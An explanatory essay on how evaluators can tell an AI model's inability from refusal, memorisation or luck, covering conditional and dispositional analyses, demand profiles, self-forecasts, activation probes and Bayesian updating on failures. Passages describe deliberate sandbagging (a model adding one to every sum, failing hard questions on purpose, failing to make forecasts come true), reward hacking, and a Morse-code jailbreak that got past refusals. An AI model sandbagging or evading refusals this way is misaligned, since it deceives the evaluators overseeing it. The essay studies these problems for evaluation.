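All of these have counterparts in AI systems. When Fable 5's classifier returned a refusal, it masked the model's ability. When the system instead passed a flagged question to Opus 4.8, the case was closer to a fink, because asking the question removed the stronger model from the system. A weak model connected to a tool that holds the answer key would mimic an ability.

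Several philosophers, the "new dispositionalists", concluded that abilities are dispositions. On Michael Fara's version, someone has the ability to A in certain circumstances if she is disposed to A when she tries to in those circumstances. A disposition can be masked, which means that something stops it from showing without removing it. So someone who has learned to do a handstand keeps the ability while standing on a rocking boat, and a model would keep its skill at chemistry if a filter blocked its answers.

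It is harder to say whether refusal training can be a mask, because it changes the model's own weights, whereas the packaging is separate from the glass. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird deny that something relatively permanent and internal to an agent can mask its dispositions. Their subject is rule-following, but their principle suggests that a model with deeply ingrained refusals has no disposition to answer. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues instead that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept internal ones. The dispute matters most for a model that refuses under every prompt, because a model that answers under some prompts shows its ability there without any change to its weights.

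Dispositional accounts also have trouble with Lehrer's kind of case. Vetter and Jaster imagine a coma that prevents a patient, Betty, from having any thoughts but leaves intact the mechanisms that would lead from one thought to the next. She still has the disposition to work out 279 + 315 in her head if she tries, yet there is a good sense in which she can't. They conclude that having an ability also requires being able to start the process. This objection seems weaker for a language model, which depends on someone else for every prompt. The most one could expect it to have is a mechanism that produces the right answer when given the right input.

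### Counting only the attempts

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They start from a definition they call orthodox and believe most people in machine learning use. Under this definition, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across queries. A query is one instance of the task, such as a pair of numbers to add, and the background conditions are roughly the test setup. A model can therefore fail under one prompt and still have the ability.

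Harding and Sharadin object that this definition lets in coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers. Their own definition requires that, under some set of background conditions, the model reliably succeeds across queries if its output is best explained by its being directed at the task.

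Harding and Sharadin propose that an evaluator find out whether an output is directed at the task by changing the input. The output should change if the edit is relevant to the task and stay the same if it is not. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 is relevant, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is not. The table shows the results one would expect. The first three rows are Harding and Sharadin's cases, and the last two extend them.

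| Situation | Original answer | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Instruction to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | 57 | 52 | 59 | No |
| Model that refuses all arithmetic | Refusal | Same refusal | Same refusal | No |
| Model that adds slightly wrongly | 56 | 57 | 56 | Yes |

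As the last row shows, an output can be directed at the task and still be wrong. Harding and Sharadin build the test into a protocol for evaluating models:

1. Write many queries for the task.
2. Choose several setups and run the queries in each.
3. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, to every output. Throw away the outputs that fail it.
4. If there is a setup in which the model reliably succeeds on the queries it tried, conclude that it has the ability. If there is no such setup, conclude that it lacks the ability.

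This separates the two chemistry models, although both scored zero out of a hundred. The evaluator throws away all hundred refusals, since the same apology would have followed whatever molecule she asked about. She is left with no evidence either way about what that model can do. From the weak model she keeps a hundred wrong answers, provided that they pass the test for trying. Leaving aside accidental successes, the point can be written as

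P(success) = P(tries) × P(success | tries).

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to sort methods of training and prompting. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, a common way to teach refusal, makes it try harmful tasks less often but mostly doesn't change its chance of success when it does try. Prompting it to reason step by step improves that chance. A model that never tries scores zero whatever its chance of success would have been, so the score doesn't measure that chance.

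Discarding outputs can distort the result. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting the result when the model tries to answer only a narrow range of queries, as Fable 5 did with the rare diseases.

The behavioural test can also misclassify failures. A model that is bad at adding might answer 54 to "23 + 34" and 61 to "23 plus 34". Because an irrelevant change altered the answer, the evaluator would discard the failure and never count it as evidence that the model cannot add. A model that deliberately adds one to every sum would answer 58 to "23 + 34", 59 when 23 becomes 24, and 58 again when "+" becomes "plus". It passes the test, so its sabotage looks like poor arithmetic. An alert evaluator would notice such a regular error but might miss a less regular one. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way of applying their definition, and they accept that evaluators may sometimes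 need to examine the model's internal computations.

A negative verdict is also hard to support because it covers setups that the evaluator hasn't tested. Under the definition, one good setup is enough to show that a model has an ability, so denying the ability means claiming that no setup would work. There are far too many possible prompts alone to test, and the protocol asks the evaluator to try only several setups. If the model fails in ten setups, she still needs a reason to think that the untested ones are no better before she can conclude that it lacks the ability.

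### Task demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, would rather measure how a system's behaviour changes with its circumstances than look for one setup in which it succeeds. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which they write as

p(v | π, θ).

The evaluator measures the probability of a behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given features π of the context and properties θ of the system. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability changes.

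Some of the features in π are task demands, which make the behaviour harder or easier to carry out. Others are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to attempt it. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives. In arithmetic, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Measuring accuracy as these demands vary gives a curve instead of a single score, and the curve could show the largest number of steps at which the system is still usually right. To measure how readily a system gives disallowed advice, Voudouris and colleagues would vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring.

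With this method, an evaluator can vary demands and incentives separately to find out why a model fails. Suppose she asks the two chemistry models easy and hard questions, each both plainly and with a note that a teacher needs the answer for an exam key. The invented percentages below show the pattern she would look for.

| Model | Easy, plain | Hard, plain | Easy, with note | Hard, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
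| Trained to refuse | 0 | 0 | 95 | 70 |
| Weak | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Both models score zero on hard questions without the note. Easier questions raise only the weak model's score, while the note raises only the score of the model trained to refuse. Once the note stops the refusals, that model's score also starts to depend on difficulty, so the evaluator can begin to measure its capability.

Real changes to a task rarely affect only its demands or only the system's incentives. Asking for bomb instructions in Morse code got past one system's refusals, but the system also had to decode Morse, so a failure could have come from either reluctance or the extra work. A sandbagging model might also fail only the hard questions on purpose, producing the same pattern of results as a weak model. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes tasks hard for language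 models, and that demands and incentives may not be the only features that matter. They also insist that evaluators define difficulty before seeing the results, because otherwise "hard" may come to mean "whatever the system fails", which would make it circular to explain a failure by the question's difficulty.

### Luck and reliability

Any account of ability has to deal with success by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, so very occasionally it would answer a chemistry question correctly.

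The conditional analysis handles luck badly. If a novice golfer happens to hole a very long putt, the analysis counts her as having been able to, because she tried and succeeded. She was able to in a weak sense, just as anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one, but philosophers usually distinguish this from an ability that involves some control. The orthodox definition does better because it requires reliability. But the seed is one of the background conditions, so in principle someone could look for a seed with which UNIFORM gets a whole test right. On Harding and Sharadin's own definition, such a run wouldn't count, because the answers don't depend on the questions. On the dispositional account, luck shows up as accuracy that doesn't change with difficulty, since a system that guesses at random on four-option questions gets about 25% right however easy or hard they are.

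How reliably a system has to succeed to count as able to do something depends on what is at stake. Jaster defines an ability by how often someone succeeds across the relevant possible situations in which they intend to, and lets the context determine how often is enough. We wouldn't usually say that a darts player who hits the bull's eye once in a hundred throws is able to hit it. But Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries.

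Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities even one success may be worrying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a working attack on a computer system, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can easily check which attempt works won't mind the failures. An evaluator who reports that a model "cannot" write such attacks should therefore state the minimum success rate she would count as being able to write them.

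### Memorised answers

A model can also succeed reliably for the wrong reason. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has simply seen every vase before, along with its label. They cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as answering yes when the two statements shared enough words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

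The conditional analysis and the orthodox definition both give credit for memorised answers if the evaluator uses only familiar questions. Harding and Sharadin would fix this by changing the questions so that recalling an answer and working it out lead to different results. Someone using the dispositional account would write new problems at each level of difficulty, since a model can recall a memorised answer to a ten-step problem as easily as one to a two-step problem.

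A model that memorised an old test may have passed it without having a general ability in the subject. If it then fails a new test on the same subject, there may have been no such ability for the new setup to hide. The model may still have had the narrower ability to answer questions it had already seen, which is useful when those questions recur.

### A model that never tries

Suppose a developer's refusal training works perfectly, so that no prompt, tool or sampling method ever produces an attempt. Harding and Sharadin recognise that this hypothetical model is a problem for their view. Intuitively, the training has removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value. They cannot treat it as true just because there are no failed attempts, since a developer could then give the weak chemistry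 model every ability in chemistry by training it to refuse all the questions.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, taken from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. On this view, someone is able to A if some action is practically available to her and she would A if she tried to do that action. A model that won't explain a procedure on request might explain it while translating a document, in which case translating is an available action of this kind. Harding and Sharadin propose to measure how available an action is by the probability that the model will produce text that performs it. A model with no such action available under any setup would lack the ability. The drawback is that availability then depends on what the model is likely to do, so a judgment about its capability partly reflects its propensities.

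Jaster reaches a similar verdict for a different reason. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so it is undefined when there are no attempts, and without a success rate there is no ability. But which situations are relevant depends on what we want to know. A world-famous juggler in a coma cannot juggle if we hold the coma fixed, but she can if we set it aside. Likewise, the perfectly trained model cannot answer if we hold its refusal training fixed, but it may be able to if we set the training aside, as a company about to publish the weights should. This treatment seems the most sensible because it lets both statements be true.

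Voudouris and colleagues expect that some systems will never show a dangerous behaviour in any test that is ethical to run. They suggest testing these systems on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. For a chemistry model, the tasks might be harmless syntheses with as many steps as the dangerous ones. The extrapolation works only if both kinds of task are hard for the same reasons, which is difficult to establish. The model must also attempt the harmless tasks, so the method would not help with a model that refuses all chemistry.

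### Where does the system end?

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat filters, tools and sampling methods as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely conventional. If a feature stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and sufficiently elaborate code around a model can amount to a new model. Voudouris and colleagues agree that no single boundary is correct, but want evaluators to say which one they are using. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, so someone studying the glass should be careful not to measure the glass and box together, just as someone studying Fable 5 should be careful not to measure it together with its classifier.

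Tools raise the opposite problem, because they add to what a system can do. Suppose a model cannot multiply two twelve-digit numbers unaided but always gets the answer with a calculator. If the system includes the calculator, it can multiply them. If the system is only the weights, it still can on Harding and Sharadin's definition, because the calculator becomes a background condition and one favourable set of conditions is enough for ability. So "the weights cannot do it" would mean that they couldn't do it with any tool, which is a much stronger claim than most evaluators intend.

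Kittle (2022) argues in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that every general ability comes with a set of circumstances that we use to assess it. In his example, four people can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, one while listening to a particular song, one to heavy metal, one to classical music and one to any music at all. None of them can do it in silence, the usual condition at memory competitions. It would be wrong to conclude that they can't memorise cards, but their abilities differ. Similarly, multiplying with a calculator and without one are different abilities, and a model can have the first but lack the second.

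Kittle counts even very contrived abilities as real. A mediocre tennis player may be able to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill, but that doesn't imply that the player can beat a champion in normal health. A model that completes a prompt containing most of the answer shows roughly this sort of ability.

The boundary also affects how much an evaluator has to rule out. If she says that nobody can get a certain answer from a chatbot on a company's website, she has to consider every prompt that a user might type, but the company has fixed the tools, filters and sampling method. If she says that the weights cannot produce the answer in any setup, she also has to consider every possible tool, filter and sampling method, including tools that nobody has built yet. Whether a person can do something with a model's help is a separate question. Voudouris and colleagues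 point out that when a group of people tries to break into a computer system with an AI model's help, the outcome depends on the team's size, skills and motivation. The group may therefore fail because of the people in it rather than the model.

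## How are failures predicted, and what do the predictions track?

An evaluator can predict a failure from the model's training, other models' results, the demands of the task, the model's own forecast, or its internal activity before it answers. She can also run an exact copy of the model first, but that amounts to giving the test early. Each method can be accurate, but they differ in how much they reveal about the model's skill.

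*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a research programme, Predictable AI, for forecasting AI performance. It separates a system's task, such as driving a car, from the task of predicting how well the system will do it. In its main example, several self-driving systems perform equally well on average, but one does badly on winding roads and another in fog. A passenger who knows the route and the weather can use these differences to predict when each system will fail, but couldn't do so from the average alone.

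One common way to score these predictions is the Brier score,

(p − v)²,

where p is the predicted probability of success and v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. Researchers average this over many tasks, and lower is better. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Someone who always predicts failure for a system that always fails scores a perfect 0, and the paper itself notes that such a system is fully predictable. Both chemistry models from the earlier example are therefore perfectly predictable to someone who knows no chemistry and has never looked at the questions. Nor does the programme require a predictor to model the causes of a system's behaviour.

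Even a useful predictor will predict failure on some tasks that a system would complete. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers used a small predictor to identify data-formatting requests that GPT-3 models would get wrong. Rejecting every request with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Since about 55% of all answers were correct, roughly 4% of the rejected requests would have succeeded.

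### Knowledge of refusal training

An evaluator who knows that a developer trained a model to refuse questions on a subject can predict that it will refuse the next one. She would make the same prediction for an easy question and a hard one, so the prediction doesn't track the model's skill. If the developer hasn't described the training, she can predict from past refusals instead, as in the case of Muse Spark, but that prediction is much less reliable if the new questions come in a different format.

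A filter that screens prompts before they reach a model is also a predictor. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a moderation system that estimates whether a model's output would break safety rules and, if so, rejects the prompt. In a test of dangerous knowledge, that rejection counts as a failure, even though predicting a harmful output is closer to predicting ability than inability. But the rejection is weak evidence of ability, because a filter may react to the topic alone.

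Evaluators can reduce the confusion by recording refusals separately from wrong answers. The same paper divides results for GPT and LLaMA models into correct, avoidant and incorrect answers. A predictor trained on all three outcomes can forecast whether a failure will be a refusal or a wrong answer, which isn't possible for one trained only on passes and failures.

### Extrapolation from other models

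Developers often predict a new model's performance from smaller ones, using what they call scaling laws. As the computing power C used in training increases, a model's average error in predicting text, its loss L, tends to follow a power law,

L ≈ aC^(−b),

with constants a and b fitted to the smaller models. A developer puts in the planned computing power and gets out an expected loss. This helps in deciding whether to train the model, but it doesn't say which questions the model will get wrong.

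An evaluator might predict a model's failures by assuming that it will fail where other models failed. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how well this works on nine evaluations, using models from six labs. Each evaluation had many conditions, such as different academic subjects, and they predicted a model's result in each condition by averaging the other models' results. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlation was 0.53, but the correlation on the capability evaluation was 0.83, because largely the same subjects were hard for all the models.

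This is weaker evidence that extrapolation tracks skill than it seems, because the same averaging reached a correlation of 0.89 on reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly, and 0.73 on lying under pressure. Models evidently share habits as well as weaknesses. If every model so far has failed a hazardous chemistry test, an evaluator can confidently predict that the next one will fail, without knowing whether the models lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. Some habits aren't shared, however. On one evaluation of whether agents violate policies, the correlation was −0.09, so other models' results didn't help predict how a model would behave.

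Extrapolation from weaker models also assumes that their successors will improve in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Reasoning models, which produce long stretches of working before they answer, are an example of how the assumption can fail. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) 
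places models on a common capability scale and finds that a forecast extrapolated from the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models.

The error was small on a scale that combines many skills, but it could be larger for a single skill. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions from 0 to 5+ on how much they demanded of various skills. One was identifying the relevant information in a problem, where non-reasoning models generally levelled off at around level 4, while reasoning models still had some success at the highest levels. An evaluator who had seen only non-reasoning models would have predicted failure on the hardest of these questions, and would sometimes have been wrong.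 A forecast based on size would also have missed the improvement, which appeared even in a reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters.

### Matching demands to abilities

These ratings are part of a method called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", which predicts a model's failures from the questions and the model's past results. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive skills such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Five of the researchers also rated a sample by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus ratings.

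They then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each scale, fitted a curve to show how a model's success rate fell as the demand rose. In its standard form, a curve of this type is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where d is the demand, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. With invented values of a = 4 and k = 2, a model would answer about 88% of questions correctly at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 12% at level 5.

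The 18 abilities form the model's profile. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. The evaluator can check this reason. If she predicts that a model will fail a chemistry question because the question demands graduate-level science and the model has managed only high-school science, her prediction tracks a lack of skill, provided the ratings and the profile are right.

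For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues used a statistical predictor instead of comparing profiles directly. It uses the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the probability that a particular model will succeed. They trained a separate predictor for each model on that model's past results. They used AUROC to measure how well each predictor separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

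The table gives the average AUROC for this predictor and two others, weighted toward stronger models. "New" means the researchers left the whole task or benchmark out of the predictor's training.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
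| Average of the question's word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings held up best on unfamiliar material, though less well for reasoning models. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, their AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure closely resembles GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. If it comes from there, it is not a percentage of correct predictions, and it does not apply to new tasks, where GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

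ADeLe comes closer than previous methods to tracking skill, but some of the failures it predicts have causes other than a lack of skill. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* explains, a demand profile describes what a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly. It doesn't describe whether the model will try. If a model refused science questions at every level, its curve for science would be low, and its profile would wrongly suggest that it lacked scientific knowledge. The battery may also contain few questions that provoke refusals, because Zhou and colleagues dropped the 0.9% of questions that GPT-4o didn't rate properly, including some that moderation filters had flagged.

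A model can also fail a question that rates high on the volume scale without lacking the skill it tests. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 95% of the time, and a question contains ten sums that must all be right. If the errors are independent, the model will pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such questions, although none of the sums is hard for it. Very weak models also fail for reasons unrelated to a question's subject. Two old models in the study, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the question instead of answering it. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that such models' curves can start well below 100% even at zero demand, because the models don't follow instructions well enough.

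A profile also describes a model in a particular test setup. The researchers ran o1 at its low reasoning setting and limited most models' answers to 2,000 tokens. Someone who uses o1's profile to predict failures at a higher setting assumes the extra reasoning won't help.

### Asking the model

Another way to predict a failure is to describe the task to the model and ask how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this with Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. The models had to give their forecasts without reasoning first, since otherwise they could have solved the task in hidden reasoning. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

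*Blind Spots* (2026) found the same overconfidence in agents that work through a command line. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough. The small models' Brier scores on the easier benchmark were between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

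Blandfort and Pawar found little sign that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. When they showed models the exact questions from an evaluation and asked each to predict its own results, the correlation with its actual results averaged 0.24. When they asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the average was 0.28. On the capability evaluation, the two figures were 0.43 and 0.40, and averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of 0.62. A model's forecast therefore seems to track which questions look hard for AI systems and to contain little information about the particular model. The frontier models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

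Training doesn't easily solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could improve narrow forecasts, but it also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the model as it was before tuning. Asking models about effort and ability, as well as confidence, may help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tests such questions and notes that stated confidence alone has given mixed results.

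Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts creates a further risk, because the model can make a forecast of failure correct by failing. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns of this sort of conflict, in which a system performs worse to improve its predictions about itself. Such a failure would not be evidence of whether the model had the skill.

### Reading activations before the answer

Researchers can also predict failures from a model's internal state instead of its self-reports. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations just before it starts to answer can be used to predict whether the answer will be right.

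They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning settings, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and five small Qwen2.5 models, most of them specialised in mathematics or code. The mathematics questions ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH, AIME and E2H-AMC), and the programming questions came from LiveCodeBench. To measure success, they had GPT-OSS-20B answer each question five times and the smaller models 50 times.

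Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For predicting success or failure, it has the form

P(success) = σ(w · h),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers left the language model unchanged and fitted only w, using questions whose results they already knew. They tried every layer, and every token in the fixed text that comes between the user's question and the model's reply. They kept whichever combination worked best on a validation set, then tested it once on separate questions. For comparison, they trained a small neural network on the same activations, and simpler predictors on the question's words or its length.

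Several of the probes worked well. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, compared with 0.64 for the word-based predictor. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 when success meant that the most common of five sampled answers was correct. On programming, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, but the word-based predictor reached 0.86, so much of what the probe detected may have been visible in the question itself.

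The results for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, again counting the most common of five answers, were less encouraging.

| Reasoning setting | Success rate | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model got better, the linear probe got worse at predicting when it would fail. The researchers trained a separate probe for each setting, so an outdated probe doesn't explain the decline. The neural network made up much of this decline at the high setting, which suggests that the activations still held information about success in a form that a linear formula couldn't extract. Timing probably matters too, because the probe uses activations from before the model begins to reason, and at the high setting the model does more of the work after that point.

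The success rates matter more than the probe's accuracy for judging whether the model lacked the ability. GPT-OSS-20B failed 13.4% of the questions at the low setting and 8.0% at the high setting. With the same weights, it must therefore have solved at the high setting at least two fifths of the questions it failed at the low one. A perfect probe for the low setting would have predicted all the failures there, but that wouldn't have shown that the model couldn't solve the problems, because the probe forecasts success at only one setting.

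The activations also separately encoded how hard people find a question. On E2H-AMC, which records how students did on each problem, probes for human difficulty reached a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, while probes for the model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. The two kinds of difficulty diverged further with more reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer responses to problems that students found hard, even when it could reliably solve them, so evaluators shouldn't treat a long response as a sign that the model can't solve the problem.

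Lugoloobi and colleagues wanted the probes mainly to save money. They sent each question to a model that was likely to solve it cheaply, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on MATH at about 70% lower cost. The reason a model would fail doesn't matter for that purpose, but it does in a safety test. A probe trained on passes and failures could learn to detect a coming refusal as easily as a gap in knowledge. The researchers took their method for choosing tokens from a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues on how models represent refusal.

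### Causes and correlations

Of these predictions, the one from refusal training has the clearest causal basis, but it identifies the cause of a refusal. A well-understood cause is therefore not enough to make a prediction evidence of inability. The cause must also be something the model lacks.

ADeLe's scales are meant to describe causes of that kind. If a question is hard because it takes a lot of logical reasoning, a version that needs less reasoning but the same knowledge should be easier. Zhou and colleagues propose this kind of "what if" analysis, but the accuracy figures above come from existing questions, on which several demands often rise together. A predictor can do well on those questions even if it attributes failures to logical reasoning when they are due to missing knowledge. An evaluator would have to change one demand at a time to check whether the predictor has identified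 the right cause.

This is easier in simple environments. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of agents that had to find rewards in a simulated space. Researchers predicted success from the reward's size, distance and position and the agent's identity, with a Brier score of about 0.15. Size and distance are plausible causes of difficulty, and researchers can test this by moving the reward closer or making it larger.

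The other predictors rely on correlation. Averages across models show that systems tend to fail on the same questions, but not why. Models' forecasts of their own success mostly match the forecasts they would make for AI systems in general. A probe finds activations that accompany failure. To learn whether those activations contribute to it, researchers would have to alter them and see whether the answers change.

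Correlations may not hold when the questions change. The predictor based on average word representations had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.48 overall and to 0.40 for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing. Presumably, it had learned which words went with failure in its training benchmarks, and the same words often went with success in the new ones.

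## How much evidence of inability does a predicted failure give?

A failure is evidence of inability only if an able system would probably have passed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. An evaluator needs two inputs. One is the prior, her probability before the test that the system is able. The other is the chance that an able system would show its ability in this test setup, which we can call q. Suppose for now that a system without the ability always fails. If the prior is π, then

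P(able | failure) = π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)].

If the prior probability that the system is able is 0.3 and q is 0.9, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the denominator is 0.73, so one failure lowers the probability to 0.041. If q is 0.2, the same failure lowers it only to 0.255. If q is 0, the probability stays at 0.3 because the failure gives no evidence of inability.

The chemistry model that refuses every question has a q of 0, and so does a sandbagging model that fails every question on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on a system's capability unless the system cooperates, because a system that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

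The prior matters too. If earlier models from the same developer all passed, the evaluator might start with a probability of 0.9 that the system has the ability, and a failure with q = 0.9 would lower that to 0.47. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means. The evaluator needs such a theory to set q, because she can't estimate how often an able system would pass without some idea of what else could make it fail.

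Systems without an ability sometimes pass by luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula that allows for this. Her subject is red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, but the same formula works for ability. If able systems pass with probability q₁ and unable ones with probability q₀, each independent failure multiplies the odds that the system is able by

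(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

On a four-option question, a guesser passes a quarter of the time. With q₁ = 0.9, a failure then multiplies the odds of ability by 0.133 instead of 0.1, and a prior of 0.3 falls to 0.054. If able and unable systems both pass at a rate of 0.9, a failure doesn't change the odds.

### Two forecasters who are never wrong

Suppose Rita and Dan each predict results for 1,000 pairs of a model and a task. In 300 of each forecaster's pairs, the model can do the task. Rita's models refuse every task, so she correctly predicts 1,000 failures. Dan's models always try, and they fail only because of difficulty. They fail all 700 tasks they can't do and 30 of the 300 they can. Dan knows the models and tasks well enough to predict exactly those 730 failures.

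| | Rita's pairs | Dan's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Able, passes | 0 | 270 |
| Able, fails | 300 | 30 |
| Unable, fails | 700 | 700 |
| Share of predicted failures where the model is able | 30% | 4.1% |

Both forecasters have a perfect Brier score. But someone who concludes "unable" from each predicted failure will be wrong in 300 of Rita's 1,000 cases and only 30 of Dan's 730. A forecast's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much evidence of inability the forecast gives.

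Watching the failures adds nothing to either forecast. Let E be everything the forecaster knows and F the failure. By Bayes' rule,

P(able | E, F) = P(able | E) × P(F | able, E) / P(F | E).

If E makes the failure certain, both of the last two probabilities are 1, so P(able | E, F) = P(able | E). Dan's forecast of failure had already lowered the probability of ability from 0.3 to 0.041, while Rita's had left it at 0.3. The failure changes neither probability.

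Real forecasts are less than certain, so the observation is worth a little. If unable systems always fail and the forecaster gives failure a probability f, then

P(able | E, F) = [P(able | E) − (1 − f)] / f.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the model has the ability, but is 99% sure that it will fail the test. The failure is then only weak evidence of inability, lowering her estimate from 0.3 to 0.293. Running the test can still be worthwhile, because a pass would have raised her estimate to 1.

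### Zero successes in many tries

If the tries are independent and q is the same each time, n failures multiply the odds of ability by (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten failures with q = 0.2 lower a prior of 0.3 to 0.044, about as far as one failure with q = 0.9. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to decide how often to search a pond before concluding that a species is absent. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, a study of amphibians in southern France, gives a formula for the number of visits. In the notation used here, the number of failures needed to bring the probability of ability down to α is

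n = [log(α/(1 − α)) − log(π/(1 − π))] / log(1 − q).

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a system has the ability, and wants enough evidence to lower that to 0.05. If q is the probability that a system with the ability would pass each test, the evaluator needs one failure when q is 0.9, ten when q is 0.2 and 104 when q is 0.02. No number of failures is enough when q is 0.

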